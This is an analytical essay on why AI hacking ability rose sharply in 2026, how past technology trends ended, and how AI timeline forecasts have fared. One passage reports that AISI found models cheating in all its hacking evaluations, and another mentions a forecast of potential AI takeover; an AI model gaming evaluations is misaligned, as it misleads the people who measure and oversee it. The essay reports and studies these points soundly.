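GPT-6 Astra made a larger advance over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, while Sol solved 34. The result suggests that progress continued after April, but we would need scores for a longer series of models on the same challenges to tell whether the rate of progress has changed.

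OpenAI has also designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which triggers stricter safeguards. OpenAI both defined this threshold and judged that the model had crossed it. The designation doesn't show how quickly capabilities improved, since a model could cross the threshold after either slow or rapid progress. Caution can also lead a company to act before a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards for biology in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the "High" level.

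### Why hacking ability grew so fast

Much of the growth is probably due to how easy it is to check success in cybersecurity tasks. Flags suit reinforcement learning, and models can often check whether an attack has worked. AISI found that extra compute seems to help most where agents can check their own work. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. But flags were just as easy to check before April 2026, so ease of checking alone can't explain why two models suddenly beat the trend.

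Better coding could have raised hacking ability without any special training, because hacking consists largely of reading and writing code. The earlier trend fits this explanation. Using METR's data, AISI calculated that the length of software tasks models can complete with 80% success had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, slightly faster than its estimate for hacking. Adding Mythos Preview shortens the software doubling time only to 4 months, which suggests a smaller gain than in hacking. However, METR's tasks were too short to measure that model properly, so the actual gain in software may have been larger.

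Larger token budgets can't explain why the two models beat AISI's trend, since every model had the same limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) found that larger budgets raised scores outside hacking too, in mathematics, on expert questions and on command-line tasks. With large budgets, newer models usually scored higher than older ones.

Higher spending is a more plausible explanation for the gains outside tests. Epoch AI reports that serious software vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for companies to search their software with Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms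 in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned.

Agents have also replaced chatbots. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes challenges that were very difficult for people who had eight hours and a chatbot based on the best models of August 2025. People without security expertise can now solve all of them with an agent. The switch to agents affects who can carry out an attack, but it can't explain AISI's trend in task length, because AISI ran the models as agents throughout.

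Deliberate training could cause a leap in hacking while other abilities grow at their usual pace. If a company suddenly gave its models many more hacking tasks to practise on, the next model would improve sharply, and later ones more slowly once those tasks became too easy to help much. The uneven gains of Mythos Preview fit this account. Epoch AI found that the model was clearly better at turning known weaknesses into working attacks, but couldn't tell whether it was much better at finding weaknesses on a fixed budget. Outsiders can't see what the companies trained on, so this remains a conjecture. A secret method at one company is less likely to be the whole cause, because models from two rivals beat the trend in the same month.

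Models that anyone can download provide another way to test this. AISI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months. If that lag holds, downloadable models should match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. A much longer delay would suggest that the leap depended on data, methods or computing power that other developers couldn't easily obtain.

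Some of the measured gain may also be false. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating would make the measured trend too steep if newer models cheat more often, and too shallow if evaluators have become better at catching them.

### From hacking to AI in general

If a general acceleration in AI explained the gains in hacking, other capabilities should also have improved faster. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best available comparison, rose by 16 points between August 2025 and September 2026, no faster than in the year before.

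If the whole frontier had moved 7 months ahead in April and stayed there, the index would have gained about 9 extra points, for a total of 25. Nine points is about three times the margin of error in recent scores, so a lasting jump of that size would probably have been visible. A 3-month lead, the lower end of Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview, would have added only about 4 points, which is harder to rule out.

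Comparing August with September could miss a temporary jump. Forecasting AI Futures estimated that Mythos Preview represented more than eight months of general progress in two months. If so, the frontier may have jumped in April and then improved slowly until it was back on the old trend. Or Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case its own jump was much larger than the frontier's.

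METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace on well-specified tasks makes some broader acceleration more plausible. But progress in hacking is a poor guide to the size of that acceleration, because hacking should benefit more than most work from current training methods. Hacking tasks are easy to grade, plentiful for practice and closely related to coding.

Anyone who picks the field with the most striking gains and applies its growth rate to other fields will also overestimate their progress, because of a selection effect. Suppose ten fields are improving at the same underlying rate, with random differences in how fast each appears to grow. The fastest will on average appear to grow at a rate about one and a half standard deviations above the mean.

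The gains are better evidence against the claim that AI ability has already levelled off everywhere. Even with AISI's fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models of April 2026 exceeded a trend that was already exponential. Any general plateau would have to exclude cybersecurity, a demanding field, and probably the programming skills it depends on.

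## How other technology trends ended, and how AI forecasts have fared

AI's hacking ability was still rising steeply in 2026, but we can infer little from that about when AI trends will flatten. Older technologies have much longer records, and some of their trends ended decades ago.

### Computer chips after 2004

Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 ran at 5 megahertz (5 million cycles a second), and its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3,800. Clock speed doubled about every 2.7 years over those 26 years. At that rate, processors would have passed 600,000 megahertz by 2024, but Intel's fastest desktop chip that year reached 6,200.

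Until the early 2000s, engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank a transistor, so smaller and faster chips didn't get much hotter. Then transistors became so small that they leaked current. The voltage could hardly fall further, and faster chips would have overheated. This limit couldn't be predicted from past clock speeds, but engineers who studied heat and leakage could see it coming.

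The number of transistors per square millimetre kept growing, though more slowly than before. It rose from about 1.1 million in a 2004 Pentium 4 to 98 million in Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, doubling every 2.8 years on average. The comparison is rough because the chips are very different, but Intel's chief executive also described a slowdown in 2015, when he said the interval between the company's chip generations had lengthened from two years to about two and a half.

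Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Programs that can divide their work among many processors, such as those that train neural networks, kept getting much faster, while others gained far less. A 2004 forecast that "computers will stop getting faster" would have been right for some programs and badly wrong for others.

### Airliners and solar panels

The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 km/h, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900. If speeds had kept growing at the same exponential rate, airliners would have reached about 2,000 km/h by 1976. Concorde entered service that year at nearly 2,200, so the extrapolation would have looked accurate. But Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than slower aircraft, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Only 14 Concordes flew for airlines, which retired them in 2003,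 and today's airliners are no faster than the 707.

Engineers had shown that faster passenger flight was possible, but few customers would pay for it. Something similar would happen in AI if the most capable agents cost more than the people they replace. Redwood Research's cost comparison showed no sign that they do on METR's tasks.

Solar panels are the opposite case. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and 82 cents in 2013. From 1980 the price fell by about 10% a year. In the early 2000s the price was well above this trend, and an observer might have concluded that the decline was over, but the price later fell back toward it.

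Not every energy technology follows such a curve. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years but has not fallen over the long term. Nuclear power in the United States became two to three times as expensive, and for decades experts forecast only about a third of its actual cost.

### Testing extrapolation on 53 technologies

To find out how reliable such trends are, Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they started from every possible year and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, using only the previous five yearly changes. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

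They treated cost as a random walk with drift. In this model the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. After an unusually bad year, the forecast therefore starts from the new, higher cost and doesn't assume a return to the old line. The expected error is

mean squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used. The error is in units of the technology's usual yearly fluctuation. The term τ comes from shocks that accumulate, and τ²/m from misjudging the average rate. The second term is larger whenever the forecast reaches further into the future than the data reach into the past. The table gives the square root of the formula, which is the typical error.

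| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes | Typical error with 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon at about this rate but were roughly 1.4 times as large, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula to account for this. More than 11 years ahead, progress was on average slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

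Some of the technologies changed trend abruptly, and Farmer and Lafond kept these changes in the data. The changes were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

The adjusted formula gives a central forecast for solar panels of 15 cents a watt in 2030, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.18. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling standard panels for about 10 cents a watt, although many were losing money at that price.

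### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The average rates were stable enough that Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved when they used more past data. For AI, this is a reason to use METR's doubling time since 2019, which is 196 days, rather than the 89 days since 2024, unless there is specific evidence that the trend changed. Reasoning models are one such piece of evidence, and the doubling time reported for METR's newest tasks is 110 days, much closer to the shorter estimate. But the recent trend covers less than three years, so most of the error in longer-term forecasts based on it will come from misjudging the rate.

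Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. On average, the yearly fluctuation was about three quarters of the yearly improvement, both measured in logarithms. If the same ratio held for METR's time horizon, which has a seven-year record and doubles every 196 days, a forecast two years ahead would typically be too high or too low by a factor of seven, or about a year and a half of progress.

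This estimate extrapolates beyond the data. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, became about 57% cheaper each year, while the time horizon more than triples each year. METR's horizons have also stayed closer to their trend line than they would have with such large fluctuations. The factor of seven is therefore probably too pessimistic for the next two years, but AI forecasts should also become less accurate the further ahead they look.

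Another difference is that Farmer and Lafond studied the cost of roughly the same product over time, such as a watt of solar capacity. The closest equivalent in AI is the falling price of a fixed capability. An AI system with a longer time horizon is more like a new product, such as a faster airliner, and the study doesn't cover trends of that kind.

The sample also makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies because their full records showed improvement, which a forecaster in the past could not have known. The time horizon may have a similar selection bias, because its steep rise drew forecasters to it.

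Forecasting from inputs instead of dates would not necessarily be more accurate. Wright's law predicts that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared it with extrapolation over time and found that the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. They give almost the same forecast when production grows exponentially. Similarly, AI forecasts based on compute will agree with those based on dates until the growth of compute changes, so we can't tell which are better before then.

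### The stall reported in late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Many people took this to mean that AI progress in general was stalling.

A month later, OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that o3's benchmark results were well above what people had expected, but that the release itself was slow and disappointing by comparison. Over the following two years, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 14 points a year.

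The reports seem to have been right about pre-training. Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that pre-training appeared to bring weaker returns than in the past, and that GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pre-trained model. Models without reasoning have gained only 6 index points a year since September 2024. But as with clock speed, developers found another source of progress when one slowed, so it was a mistake to treat a limit on one method as a limit on AI.

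Forecasters have underestimated AI before. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in 12, but both groups also underestimated progress on several mathematics and knowledge benchmarks.

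### Too fast, then too slow

Greenblatt has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. After GPT-5 fell well short of the eight-hour time horizon he had thought plausible, he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He also forecast that the time horizon would double about every 170 days over the next two years.

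On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three and a half hours. Doubling every 170 days would have brought that to 17 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The best models can reportedly finish tasks of about 40 hours, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.3, or four to five months of progress at the recent rate. This comparison is rough because the tasks have changed again since then.

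Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi. METR's central estimates for Anthropic imply a factor of about 1.7. If AI's share of the increase were still 80%, the low end of METR's estimates would imply about 1.2, which is within Greenblatt's forecast range.

Redwood Research, Greenblatt's organisation, has since published a much bolder prediction. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a time horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability by the end of 2026, but only hours or days at 90%. The forecast covers software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It will be wrong if the best agents cannot complete half of such tasks that take a person a year, though the result will depend heavily on who picks the tasks.

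### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which an AI company has superhuman programmers by March 2027 and rapid automation of research follows. The *Timelines Forecast* behind it (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave a substantial chance of superhuman coders by 2027, assuming no major catastrophe, serious supply chain disruption, or slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves. The following month, Lifland revised the model and moved his dates somewhat later.

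A forum post, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), judged that progress at the end of September 2025 was about one month behind the AI 2027 scenario, but noted that the early predictions were the easiest to check. The AI 2027 team later estimated that reality had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, superhuman programmers would arrive 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, in early 2028 rather than March 2027.

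The 65% depends heavily on which measures it includes, as a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts shows. Revenue at leading AI companies had reached 80% of the predicted level, but uplift, the speed-up AI gives developers, had reached only 17%. A critic argued that the overall grade mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are poor measures of what AI can do in practice. Someone pointed out in reply that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

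The forecast got a low grade for uplift partly because its estimate for early 2025 was too high. In comments on the grading, the AI Futures Project attributed the error to not yet having seen METR's study, which found that AI slowed developers down. It now thinks uplift in late 2025 was about as high as it had estimated for early 2025. The low grade still counts against the forecast, because practical speed-up matters more than revenue to a prediction of automated research.

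### Forecasts revised in 2026

The group's dates moved later and then earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. He changed his date partly because METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1.

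In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would, so they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

Three months later, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the group changed its forecast sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work exists before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

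Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that METR's numbers imply. When they kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's data about itself, and an error in those sources would push their dates in the same direction. Keeping a forecasting model's fastest runs also assumes the rest of the model is sound, even though it had just made a very poor prediction. Lifland and colleagues explored why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

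Naam thinks the charts behind these updates are misleading about AI's current abilities and future growth, though he says the forecasters have made some stunningly accurate predictions. It would be strong evidence against his view if the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time began to double every four months.

Zvi agrees with the direction of the update but thinks it goes too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. That forecast is hard to score because a "potential" takeover could be a correct prediction even if nothing happens.

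Among the slower forecasts, the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' compute. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted implies that growth would level off completely, and much earlier, but later models have already far exceeded its ceiling.

| Forecast | Condition | What would count against it |
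|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Companies still relying on human researchers at the end of 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, or something close, by the end of 2028 (Zvi, November 2026) | Nothing done to slow development | AI research still depending on people at the start of 2029 |
| Slower growth in time horizons from 2026 or 2027 (*METR Time Horizons*, early 2026) | Reinforcement learning has a sizeable share of compute | A doubling time of about four months throughout 2027 |

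Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel laureates in most fields would emerge by late 2026 or early 2027, so the forecast can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%, using its own, more precise definition.

It will be harder to judge which of the forecasts for 2027 was better. Suppose Lifland and colleagues mean 60% by "likely" and Zvi means 45% by "under 50%". If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, that would favour the higher forecast by only 1.3 to 1. If none arrives, that would favour the lower one by 1.4 to 1. Neither forecast would apply if there were a deliberate slowdown. Measurements along the way are more informative, especially whether Anthropic's progress speeds up beyond twice its old rate. The model with the February 2027 median can be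 tested earliest, because a superhuman AI researcher arrives by then in half of its simulations.
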